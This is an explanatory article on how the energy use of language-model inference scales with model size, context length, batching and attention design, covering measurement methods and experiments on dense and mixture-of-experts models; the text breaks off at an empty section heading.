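# Energy use of frontier AI models: how it scales with model size and context length, and what trend data show

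## How language models use energy, and how it is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or a document, it produces a reply one small piece at a time, and the processors running it draw electricity throughout. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, known as accelerators. Developers have tended to make these models larger and able to take longer inputs, so one might expect each reply to use more energy than it used to.

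Whether AI energy use is falling depends on what one counts. Energy per word can fall while energy per task rises, because a newer model writes more words to complete the task. Both can fall while total energy use rises, because more people use the models. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which better software and hardware keep reducing the energy needed to run a model of a given ability, but bigger models and growing demand more than offset the savings.

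### What happens when a model answers

Models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference, as distinct from training, which produces the model.

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numerical weights set during training. In a dense model, every token passes through all of them. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model has two parameter counts. The total count determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count is the number of parameters it uses to compute a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, stores 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them per token.

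A language model produces an answer in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed is the main limit. During decode, it writes the output one token at a time. Each step has to fetch weights from memory again, so memory speed is usually the main limit. Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for those tokens, called keys and values, the server stores them in the KV cache and rereads them at every step.

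The KV cache grows with context length, which is the number of tokens the model processes in a given request. People often confuse this with the context window, the largest context length a model accepts. When a model with a million-token window answers a 200-token question, the context length is a few hundred tokens, and the unused part of the window adds essentially no energy use.

Decoding for one user at a time would waste a lot of energy, because the chip would read billions of weights to produce a single token. Servers therefore process many requests in a batch, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a two-GPU server and raised the rate of incoming requests from one to sixteen per second. The server's power rose by about a sixth while its output nearly quadrupled, so energy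 per output token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that serving one request at a time on an eight-GPU server took, on average, 6.6 times as much energy per token as keeping the server full. The ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 across models and tests.

The same model's energy per token varies with the hardware, how busy the server is, and the length of the requests. Long requests fill memory with KV cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

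Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text they produce before the answer. The user may never see this text, but generating it uses energy like any other output, and there can be a lot of it.

### Per token, per query, per task, in total

Energy use can be counted per token (one unit of text), per query (one prompt and its reply) or per task (a piece of work, such as fixing a software bug, that may take many queries, including failed ones). Total energy is what a service, a company or a country's data centres use over a given period. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for American data centres at 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, a figure that combines AI with other computing.

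An invented example shows how far these can drift apart. Suppose a company replaces an older model with a newer one that needs half the energy per token but reasons at length, and customers start handing it bigger jobs. (One watt-hour, Wh, is 3,600 joules, J.)

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 1 J | 0.5 J | halved |
| Tokens per query | 500 | 2,000 | ×4 |
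| Energy per query | 500 J (0.14 Wh) | 1,000 J (0.28 Wh) | ×2 |
| Queries per task | 2 | 5 | ×2.5 |
| Energy per task | 1,000 J (0.28 Wh) | 5,000 J (1.4 Wh) | ×5 |
| Tasks per day | 1 million | 3 million | ×3 |
| Total energy per day | 278 kWh | 4,167 kWh | ×15 |

The top row shows a 50% improvement and the bottom row shows a fifteenfold increase, and both are correct. The opposite can also happen: a bigger model might use more energy per token but less per task if it gets the task right the first time.

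Measurements also show that energy per token and energy per response can change by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues gave their model competition mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off and then on. Energy per token barely changed (29.75 J against 29.80 J), but the model wrote 75% more tokens, and energy per problem rose from 178 to 313 kJ. They ran one request at a time, so longer answers could not reduce the number of requests processed together. When a server processes many requests at once, longer outputs raise energy per token too. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary conversation with reasoning-heavy problem solving on Qwen 3 32B. The longer outputs cut the largest workable batch from 512 requests to 128, and energy per token doubled, from 0.151 to 0.312 J. Energy per response rose from 95 to 2,192 J, a factor of 23.

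Per-token figures can also mislead, especially for long inputs, because researchers commonly divide all the energy, including prefill, by the number of *output* tokens. A request with a huge input and a one-line answer then looks very inefficient, although the model has processed plenty of text. This is part of why Luo and colleagues got 58 J per output token for a coding agent (a model that works in a loop, calling software tools and taking their results back in as new input), 63 times their figure for a busy chat server. The agent's context grew with every turn, it ran alone without batching, and the server kept drawing power while the tools ran. A coding task took about 830 Wh on average.

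### What an energy figure includes

Every energy figure also has a system boundary, which defines the equipment it covers. The narrowest common boundary includes only the accelerators. Chung, Wu and colleagues measured at that level, on the grounds that accelerators account for 50–70% of data-centre power. At that share, if the accelerators use 1 Wh, the whole data centre uses roughly 1.4 to 2 Wh.

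The research group Epoch AI breaks the difference into layers, using the specifications of a recent NVIDIA system at peak load. For every 1 Wh the GPUs use, the whole server uses 1.53 Wh, including ordinary processors, internal connections and storage. Network switches and management machines bring the total to 1.74 Wh, and cooling, lighting and power delivery losses bring it to 2.44 Wh. By this estimate, the GPUs take about 40% of the power, below the 50–70% range. The two figures need not conflict, since Epoch AI used equipment specifications for one design and assumed peak operation. However, an estimate of a building's energy use from a chip figure depends on the multiplier chosen.

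Data-centre engineers express the last layer as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. Google reports 1.09 across its fleet, while *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites an industry average of about 1.56 from the Uptime Institute. An average data centre would therefore use over 40% more electricity than one of Google's to run the same computers doing the same work.

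Operators keep spare machines switched on so that a surge in traffic or a breakdown does not leave users waiting. These idle machines draw power that a laboratory test on a fully loaded server does not measure. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. When they raised that to 30% and also assumed that inference servers run at higher load, their projection for American data centres in 2030 grew by more than a fifth.

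A chip's measured energy use depends on which components the measurement includes. Yang and Armour compared NVIDIA's small GB10 with a larger workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000. Measured at the GPU's own supply, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the larger card for the same work. But that measurement excludes the GB10's memory, while the larger card's includes its memory. With the whole GB10 package included, both processor cores and memory, the GB10 used 1.03 times as much energy as the larger card.

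Some figures also count energy used before the query was sent. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which most per-query figures omit.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that public figures for energy per query differ by more than a factor of ten, and attributes this partly to differing measurement boundaries and partly to tests that ignore batching. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that two benchmarks imply roughly 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt for the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Their own figure for a median prompt to Google's Gemini was 0.10 or 0.24 Wh, depending on the boundary and on which data centres they sampled. If those two figures appeared with different dates,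 readers could easily mistake the difference for a trend.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers have to calculate energy per token because no instrument in common use measures it directly. Sensors measure power, in watts, at intervals. Researchers multiply each reading by the length of its interval, add up the results to get energy, and divide by the number of tokens or other units they are counting.

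The cheapest power sensor is the one already on the GPU board, which infers current from the voltage across a small resistor. The driver software makes its readings available to anyone using the machine. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these readings on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, checking some against an external meter. The errors were about ±5%, or ±35 watts on a 700-watt chip, far more than the ±5 watts given in NVIDIA's documentation. On the A100 and H100, which much of the published work uses, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time. Repeated runs of one short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. The readings also update only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). These sampling limits are unlikely to matter much for a server that writes text steadily for several minutes, since the unsampled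 moments should resemble the sampled ones. They matter more for brief events, such as the prefill of a single short prompt.

The GPU sensor also doesn't measure the rest of the machine. In the coding runs by Luo and colleagues, the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The two GPUs took 785 watts, the CPUs 333 and memory 14. The remaining 274 went to fans, conversion losses and other parts. Across all their workloads, GPU readings alone left out 41–45% of the server's energy. To measure the rest, Luo and colleagues added readings from the CPUs' energy counters and the sensors on the server's management board. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the same kinds of reading, with a rack-mounted meter where one exists. It also tags each sample as prefill or decode, so researchers can tell whether a long input or a long output is responsible for the energy use.

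A meter between the machine and the wall socket measures the energy used by everything inside the case. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) used a plug-in meter costing under ten euros, with a camera recording its display, to check two popular software estimators across 50 models. The estimates were off by up to 40%. CodeCarbon, which reads the processors' counters, always underestimated energy use because it doesn't measure the power supply, cooling or peripheral devices. A wall meter requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most rented cloud hardware. It also can't separate the energy used by each component or measure the cooling equipment outside the machine.

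Some authors estimate energy by multiplying running time by the chip's rated power instead of measuring it. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this overstated GPU energy by as much as 4.1 times, because chips seldom draw their full rated power. For larger models, Fischer found that estimates based on a fixed rating were lower than the readings from a wall meter, which also counts the energy used by everything around the chip.

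Only operators can measure a working service. Google's engineers recorded power at the machines' power supplies, matched machines to the models running on them, counted idle time, applied the PUE, and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer. This method covers real traffic and spare capacity, which no laboratory test does. It leaves out training, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre. More seriously, outsiders see only the averages a company chooses to release and cannot repeat the measurement.

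All of these methods run into the same difficulty over batching, since a meter cannot tell which of several hundred simultaneous requests used a given joule. Chung, Liu and colleagues deal with it by waiting until the batch is full and then computing

energy per request = (energy used ÷ tokens generated, while the batch is full) × average output tokens per request.

This gives a sound average for a given mix of requests, but it cannot be used to determine how much energy one unusually long prompt used. Studying the effect of context length therefore requires experiments that deliberately vary the length.

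### Where the evidence comes from

Some of the evidence is theoretical, based on calculations of how much arithmetic and memory traffic a token requires. Some comes from controlled experiments on open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run them and measure their energy use. A few companies have released figures for their own services, and outsiders estimate the rest. Several groups have assembled time series from one or more of these sources.

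Data are scarcest for the models people most want to know about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither parameter counts nor energy per token for their leading models. Yang and Armour measured 86 open-weight checkpoints, of up to 400 billion parameters, using the same tests and the same kind of sensor. They could not measure any closed models, because customers who reach a model over the internet have no access to the machine it runs on.

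## What arithmetic and memory traffic predict

A model's dimensions are enough to estimate how much arithmetic it does for each token and how much data it moves from memory to the processor. Both use energy, and they grow differently with model size and context length.

### Arithmetic per token

A language model is a stack of layers. Within them, a list of numbers represents each token, and the length of that list is the model's width. As a token passes through, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. So

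weight arithmetic per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* applies the same rule to GPT-4o. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses six operations per parameter instead of two, which suits training because training also requires computing corrections to the weights. The method then fits other factors to measured energy, so the excess may partly cancel in the total, but the split between arithmetic and memory is doubtful.

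The other part of the arithmetic is attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. In each layer, the model compares the new token's "query" with the stored key of every earlier token, then adds up the stored values, giving the best matches the most weight. The comparison takes about 2 × width operations per earlier token, and the adding up takes the same again:

attention arithmetic per token ≈ 4 × context length × width × layers.

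*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) works through this count one matrix at a time. For a standard layer, it gives 24 × width² operations for the weights and 4 × context × width for attention, so the two are equal when the context is six times the width.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient example because it is dense and Meta published its dimensions (80 layers and a width of 8,192). Processing each token takes about 140 billion operations for the weights, plus 2.6 million for attention for every token of context. At 1,000 tokens of context, attention takes under 2% as many operations as the weights, and the two are equal at about 53,000 tokens.

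### Memory traffic during decode

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B occupies 140 GB, and the server reads all of it once per decode step for the whole batch. The KV caches aren't shared, because each request has its own history. This gives

bytes read per output token ≈ weight bytes ÷ batch size + cache bytes per token × context length.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) build their energy model on this sum in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*. They define batch size as the number of requests that produced a token in that step, which can be well below the server's configured limit.

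The cache term follows from the model's shape. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and Llama 3.1 70B stores keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers each. Every token therefore adds

2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 80 layers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. A 100,000-token context takes up 33 GB, and the server reads all 33 GB again for each new token.

During decode at batch 32, each output token's share of the weight reads is 140 ÷ 32 = 4.4 GB. Cache reads exceed that at about 13,000 tokens of context, far below the context length at which attention arithmetic exceeds weight arithmetic.

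Increasing the batch size doesn't change the amount of arithmetic per byte of cache read, because doubling the batch doubles both the arithmetic and the cache traffic. Erdil's (2025) formula in *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives about 8 operations per byte for Llama's design, whereas NVIDIA's H100 can perform roughly 300 in the time it takes to read one byte.

Long contexts also increase the amount of weight data read per output token, because fewer requests fit in a batch. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. The weights leave about 500 GB free, enough for 15 requests of 100,000 tokens. Each output token's share of the weight reads is then 9.3 GB instead of 4.4 GB.

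### Mixture-of-experts models

In an MoE model, the arithmetic depends on active parameters, but memory traffic is harder to predict, because the server has to read every expert (sub-network) that any token in the batch needs. Erdil estimates the expected number of experts read per layer as

n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b),

where n is the number of experts in the layer, s is n divided by the number active for each token, and b is the batch size. The reasoning is short. A given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. The server reads the expert in every other case.

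The last column below compares the energy used by a layer with 256 experts, of which 8 are active per token (s = 32), with that of a dense layer with the same total number of parameters. The comparison uses energy figures for NVIDIA's A100 from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026): 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation and 105 picojoules per byte read from main GPU memory. It covers only the expert weights and ignores idle power.

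| Batch size | Experts read | Experts read ÷ batch size | Energy relative to dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 | 53% |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 | 16% |

The MoE layer does one thirty-second of the dense layer's arithmetic at every batch size. For a single request it also reads one thirty-second of the weights, so it uses about one thirty-second of the energy, although serving one request at a time is inefficient for either design. At batch 32, the requests together need nearly two thirds of the experts. Reading weights takes far more energy than arithmetic at that batch size, so the MoE layer uses about half as much energy as the dense layer. At batch 1,024 the server reads every expert, but so many tokens share each read that arithmetic again accounts for a significant share of the dense layer's energy, and the MoE layer avoids most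 of that share.

The batch has to be very large for this because the tokens are spread across the experts. On the A100 figures, reading a 16-bit weight takes as long as using it for 150 tokens, so the two times are equal in a dense layer at a batch of 150. With 8 of 256 experts active, each expert processes on average one token in 32, so the batch has to reach about 4,800.

Erdil's formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and evenly, and he notes that this fails for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send every token through a "shared" expert. *MoE-Spec* (McDanel, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from OLMoE, a small model that has 64 experts per layer and activates 8 per token. For 31 tokens, the formula predicts about 63 experts per layer, but the model used 39 on average. Those tokens were alternative guesses at how a single text would continue, so they would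 tend to need the same experts. Unrelated requests from different users should use closer to the predicted number, though probably still fewer.

The total parameter count also determines how many chips the model needs, even when the server doesn't read every parameter. The weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B take up 794 GB at 16 bits, which requires ten 80 GB chips, although its 17 billion active parameters alone would fit on one. Each additional chip draws power while it waits, and passing tokens between chips uses energy too. An operator with enough traffic can spread this energy use over a very large batch, but someone running the same model for a small office can't.

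### Attention designs that change the context terms

The worked figures for Llama depend on its type of attention. Developers have changed attention designs largely to shrink the KV cache. The table shows how several designs would change the context terms for a model with Llama 3.1 70B's shape at 100,000 tokens. The window, latent and selection sizes are illustrative.

| Attention design | Cache read per new token | Attention operations per new token |
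|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 262 GB | 262 billion |
| Grouped-query (Llama's own) | 33 GB | 262 billion |
| Grouped-query with a 4,096-token window | 1.3 GB | 11 billion |
| Latent, 512 numbers per layer | 8 GB | 1,050 billion |
| Sparse, 2,048 tokens selected | 0.7 GB, plus scoring | 5 billion, plus scoring |
| Linear | fixed | fixed |

In the original multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. *Grouped-query attention* lets several query heads share one set. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be with multi-head attention. The arithmetic stays the same, because every query head still does its own comparisons.

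The effect is large enough to see in small models. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2 1.5B, which uses grouped-query attention, produced 49 tokens per joule on an H100, averaged over many input and output lengths, while OPT 1.3B, a slightly smaller model with multi-head attention, produced 21. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one request at a time, lengthening the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised decode energy per token by 17–18% in two multi-head models and 3–4% in two grouped-query ones. For OPT 1.3B, one of the multi-head models, the byte formula predicts an increase of about an eighth, somewhat less than measured.

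*Sliding-window attention* lets each token attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens. Energy use per token grows until the context fills the window and then stays level. Many models use the window in some layers and full attention in the rest, so their energy use per token keeps rising, but more slowly. Chkir and colleagues attribute some of the flatness they saw in Mistral 7B to the window. That is probably a mistake, because the model's original window was 4,096 tokens and their longest test used only 2,000 (1,800 of context and 200 of output).

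DeepSeek introduced *latent attention*, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer instead of separate keys and values. By Erdil's figures, DeepSeek-V3 caches about 60 KB per token, compared with 360 KB for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with grouped-query attention. With 100,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3 therefore reads about 6 GB of cache to generate each new token, while Mistral Large 2 reads 36 GB. But DeepSeek-V3 does four times as much attention arithmetic as it would with ordinary heads. Erdil calculates that the chip's arithmetic speed can limit such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, when memory speed would still limit most others.

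In *sparse attention*, a low-compute scoring step picks out the earlier tokens that look most relevant, and the model applies full attention only to those. The scoring step usually still has to go over the whole context, so the work per token still grows somewhat with context length. The cache stays the same size because the next token may need different entries.

*Linear attention* and the related state-space models replace the cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token, so energy use per token no longer depends on context length. Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference* reports this flat pattern for one such model, Mamba2, and finds that newer designs of this kind also used 25–43% less energy to read long prompts. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text, which is one reason developers often combine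 these layers with some ordinary attention.

### Does doubling the context quadruple the energy?

Full attention compares every token with every other during prefill, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. People often conclude that doubling the context quadruples the resources needed. Dejan AI's *Quadratic Attention Cost*, for instance, puts the increase at roughly four times for both compute and memory. But attention is only part of the model's work, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't establish a fourfold increase overall.

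Doubling a prompt doubles the weight arithmetic and quadruples the attention arithmetic, so the total depends on which is larger. For Llama 3.1 70B they are equal at a prompt of about 107,000 tokens. This is twice the figure for decode because a token in the middle of a prompt only looks back over half of it. (Software that calculates all the pairs and discards half would put the crossover back at 53,000.)

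| Context doubles from | Prefill arithmetic | Bytes read per output token, batch 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | ×2.0 | ×1.1 |
| 10,000 tokens | ×2.2 | ×1.4 |
| 100,000 tokens | ×3.0 | ×1.9 |
| 1 million tokens | ×3.8 | ×2.0 |

The lower rows assume enough chips to hold the caches and a version of the model that accepts such long inputs. Prefill comes close to quadrupling only at around a million tokens. The energy for each output token never more than doubles, since the model reads the context only once per new token. The claim about memory is out of date as well. Current software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full grid of comparisons, so memory use grows in proportion to the context.

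*SweetSpot* makes a similar claim, that the quadratic term dominates prefill. Its operation counts don't support this for the models it tested. Their widths run from 1,536 to 4,096, so the quadratic and linear terms would be equal at 9,000 to 25,000 tokens, but the longest input was 4,096 tokens. In the later SIMPLE paper, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues dropped the quadratic term and fitted prefill energy as a straight line in input length.

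Doubling the length of a model's output can nearly quadruple its energy use. The model takes twice as many steps, and by the end each step reads a cache covering twice as much text, so the total approaches four times as much once cache reading dominates. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' law predicts that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model uses 312 J to write 3,515 tokens and 1,125 J to write 7,330, which is 3.6 times the energy for 2.1 times the text. These predictions are for heavily batched requests. With one request at a time, reading the weights would use far more energy than reading the cache at these lengths, so the total would be closer to double.

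Storing a prompt's results for reuse removes much of the prefill, but the model must still read the whole context during decode. The SIMPLE paper considers a typical request to GitHub's coding assistant: 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. For Llama 3.1 8B it predicts 669 J, against 138 J for a request containing only the 5,000 new tokens. Nearly all of the difference comes from rereading the cache during decode. However, the input is sixteen times longer than any used to fit the law, and the linear fit for prefill shouldn't hold at that length. Each new token must still attend to the 63,000 cached ones, which by the formulas above takes about twice as much arithmetic as the weights do, so the cached request probably uses more than 669 J.

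### From operations and bytes to joules

Multiplying the number of operations and bytes by a fixed energy for each gives an estimate of energy per output token. With the A100 values used above, Llama 3.1 70B would need about 15 J per output token for a single request with 1,000 tokens of context. At batch 32, it would need 0.6 J with the same context length and 4.2 J with 100,000 tokens. The ratios between these estimates are useful, but the calculation is too simple for the joule figures to be reliable.

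A chip draws power whenever it is on, including while it waits for memory or for other chips, so the same operations use more energy when they take longer. Runs that take equal time can also involve very different amounts of work. Among the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured, some with running times within 10% of each other differed in energy per GPU by a factor of up to 6.6.

Energy use also depends heavily on how well the work fits the hardware. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size, and when a batch is too small to fill a block, they pad it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that at small batch sizes, the GPU performed up to 64 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 8B needed. The extra operations took no extra time because the chip was already waiting for memory, but together with the data movement they caused, they accounted for up to a fifth of the energy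 used beyond idle power.

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the weight traffic. If the KV cache stays at 16 bits, cache traffic at batch size 32 then overtakes weight traffic at a context length of under 7,000 tokens, down from 13,000. Lower weight precision can therefore reduce a model's energy use while making it more sensitive to context length.

In the SIMPLE paper, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted one fixed energy rate per operation and one per memory access to 13 dense models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100. Predictions from these two rates missed the measured energy per token by 39% on average. Their four-term law, which has separate coefficients for prefill, cache reading and the fixed work of generating a token, missed by 12%, and by 13% on models left out of the fitting.

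The fitted memory rate in the cruder version is about 2 picojoules per byte, far below the hardware figure of 93 that *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses for the same chip. Batching probably explains the gap. The formula counts a full read of the weights for every request, but in these tests up to 1,024 requests shared each read, which pushed the fitted energy per byte down. A rate obtained this way would badly underestimate the energy use of a lightly loaded server.

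The Token-Energy Law addresses the problem by adding decode time as a separate term and fitting its coefficients anew for each combination of model and hardware. On runs not used in the fitting, its estimates came within 3.73% of the measured averages. Niu and colleagues do not claim that a single value for energy per byte applies to all systems. Their estimates also use the measured running time, so predicting the energy use of an untested system would require predicting its speed separately.

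TokenJoule takes a different route, with no fitting to language-model runs at all:

energy = sum of (activity × energy cost of that activity) + idle power × time.

The predictor's activity counts include padded operations and traffic at each level of the chip's memory, and its figures for the energy each activity uses come from published hardware tests. Karfakis and colleagues compared its predictions with readings from A100 GPUs for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The average error for inference was 3.4% on one GPU and 6.8% on several, and for training it was 4.4% on one and 3.0% on several. On 81 inference runs published by another group, the error was 9.5%, compared with 16.1% for that group's own predictor, which had been tuned to measurements.

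Physical accounting therefore predicts energy use well when the inputs are known in detail. TokenJoule requires the model's exact dimensions, the chip, the batch size and how the work is divided among GPUs. For a closed model, almost all of these would be guesses, and the resulting error would be far larger than the method's own error of a few per cent. The readings also covered only the GPUs, and the single-GPU tests ran at a fixed clock speed, which makes energy easier to predict than on a busy public service.

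## Experiments on model size, dense and mixture-of-experts

When reading weights takes most of the energy, a dense model's energy per token should rise roughly in proportion to its parameter count. Experiments on open-weight models mostly find slower growth. Results for mixture-of-experts models vary more and depend heavily on how many tokens the server processes at once.

### Dense models

The result closest to proportional growth comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a single A100, with 64 tokens of input and 256 of output each time. They sampled the GPU's power every 100 milliseconds and subtracted what it drew when idle. Two curves fitted the results well. With P as the number of parameters in billions, they are

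energy = 28.2 + 57.7 × P joules

energy = 76.6 × P^0.91 joules.

An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the parameters raises energy use by 88%, rather than the 100% that exact proportionality (an exponent of 1) would give. The reported R² is 0.998, so the fit accounts for nearly all the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the Qwen2.5 family has only five sizes in this range and the largest ones dominate the fit. The two curves agree at 14 billion parameters (about 840 J) but give 57 and 41 J at 0.5 billion.

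Wang and colleagues don't give the batch size for this test, but they seem to have run one request at a time. Energy per output token rises by 0.23 J for each billion parameters. Reading a billion 16-bit parameters from an A100's memory takes about 0.21 J, using TokenJoule's figure of 105 picojoules per byte. The near-linear result is therefore roughly what one would expect if the GPU read all the weights for each token of a single reply.

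In TokenPowerBench, Niu and colleagues also measured energy growing more slowly than parameter count, though at a different rate from the previous study. Going from the 1B to the 70B version of Llama 3 multiplied the parameters by 70 but energy per token by only 7.3, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.47. This result contradicts the paper's statement that energy "rises faster than the parameter count" within each model family.

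The setups probably explain most of the difference. Niu and colleagues used a server with four H100s and counted the whole machine's power, including processors, memory and fans. A 1B model can't keep that much hardware busy, so each token carries a large share of the machine's fixed power draw. This raises small models' measured energy and flattens the curve. Subtracting idle power, as Wang and colleagues did, has the reverse effect.

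Two other sets of measurements fall between these results or below them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares an 8B and a 32B model on one H100. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama models on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The exponents below use the models' nominal sizes.

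| Measurement | Parameters | Energy per token | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B to 14B, one A100, idle power subtracted | ×28 | ×21 | 0.91 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 8B to 32B, one H100 | ×4 | ×2.7–3.0 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama 1B to 8B, 16 requests with 2,048-token prompts | ×8 | ×3.6 | 0.62 |
| Niu and colleagues, Llama 3 1B to 70B, whole four-GPU server | ×70 | ×7.3 | 0.47 |
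| Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama 1B to 8B, one request with a 512-token prompt | ×8 | ×2.2 | 0.39 |

Small models leave the GPU idle more of the time. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran four requests together and generated 128 tokens for each, the GPU was active 57% of the time with the 8B model and 29% with the 1B model. The rest of the time, it drew power while waiting for instructions from the CPU. This waste matters less as models grow, so an exponent measured on very small models is probably too low for large ones.

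### Mixture-of-experts models in the data centre

Chung and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests under realistic load in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. They covered 46 models and seven tasks: chat, hard science questions, code completion, image questions, video questions, image generation, and video generation. They tested 1,858 configurations on H100s and the newer B200s, varying the batch size and number of GPUs. The language models ran on vLLM, a widely used serving program. They generally compared models using the configuration in which each used the least energy per token.

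The main comparison of model sizes used the Qwen 3 family on the science questions, with reasoning switched on. Among the dense models (8B, 14B and 32B), energy per token rose with size. The dense 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as the MoE model 30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. But the MoE model 235B-A22B used more than the dense 32B, even though it has fewer active parameters. Its weights take up 470 GB at 16 bits, which requires at least three B200 GPUs of 180 GB each, while the dense 32B fits on one.

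The saving of 3.56 times is well short of the tenfold difference in active parameters. At large batch sizes the server reads nearly every expert anyway, so the MoE model mainly saves arithmetic. Some of the saving also comes from the MoE model's smaller KV cache, which is unrelated to its use of experts. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 48 layers with 4 sets of keys and values in each, while the dense 32B has 64 layers with 8, so the dense model's cache is about 2.7 times as large per token. This difference matters because the answers averaged about 7,000 tokens.

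Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, isolated the contribution of the experts more directly by running the same 30B-A3B model on two RTX A6000 workstation cards and counting how many of the 128 experts in each layer a batch used. Batches of 16 requests used 49 on average, and batches of 64 used 77. The number of tokens quadrupled, but the number of experts read rose by just over half, and energy per token fell from 3.79 to 1.54 J.

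Both counts are far below the 82 and 126 that Erdil's formula predicts for independent, evenly spread choices of experts. The tokens came from encyclopedia articles, and a more varied mix of requests might need more experts. Still, the formula seems to overstate how quickly batching reduces an MoE model's advantage in memory traffic.

Pina and De Silva then changed the number of experts read while keeping the model and batch size fixed. Their routing rule lets each token keep its top few choices and fills the remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. This cut the experts read by 31% and energy per token by 18% with 64 requests in the batch, and by 25% and 12% with 16. The model's predictions changed little, and any loss on two benchmarks of 500 questions each was too small to distinguish from noise. They estimate that about 58% of the energy at batch size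 64 varies with the number of experts read. The estimate is rough because it rests on two points, but the experiment is useful because it isolates this factor.

MoE models also use the hardware less efficiently, because the router splits each batch among many experts. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that when a Qwen 3 MoE model processed 821 tokens together, most experts received fewer than 200 of them. An A100 needs roughly 256 to 512 tokens per expert for full efficiency. Wang and colleagues found the same problem comparing 30B-A3B with the dense Qwen2.5 32B. As the batch grew, the dense model's use of the GPU's arithmetic units rose from 42% to 77%, but the MoE model's stayed at 28–34%. The MoE model was 4.6 times as fast as the dense one in prefill but only 2.4 times as fast in decode, where choosing experts and related bookkeeping took 19–28% of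 the time.

TokenPowerBench reports a similar saving for an older design, Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B. The model has about 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and it needed roughly as much energy per token as a dense 8B model. Niu and colleagues found that it used two to three times less energy than dense models of similar accuracy.

### Why a small device gave the opposite result

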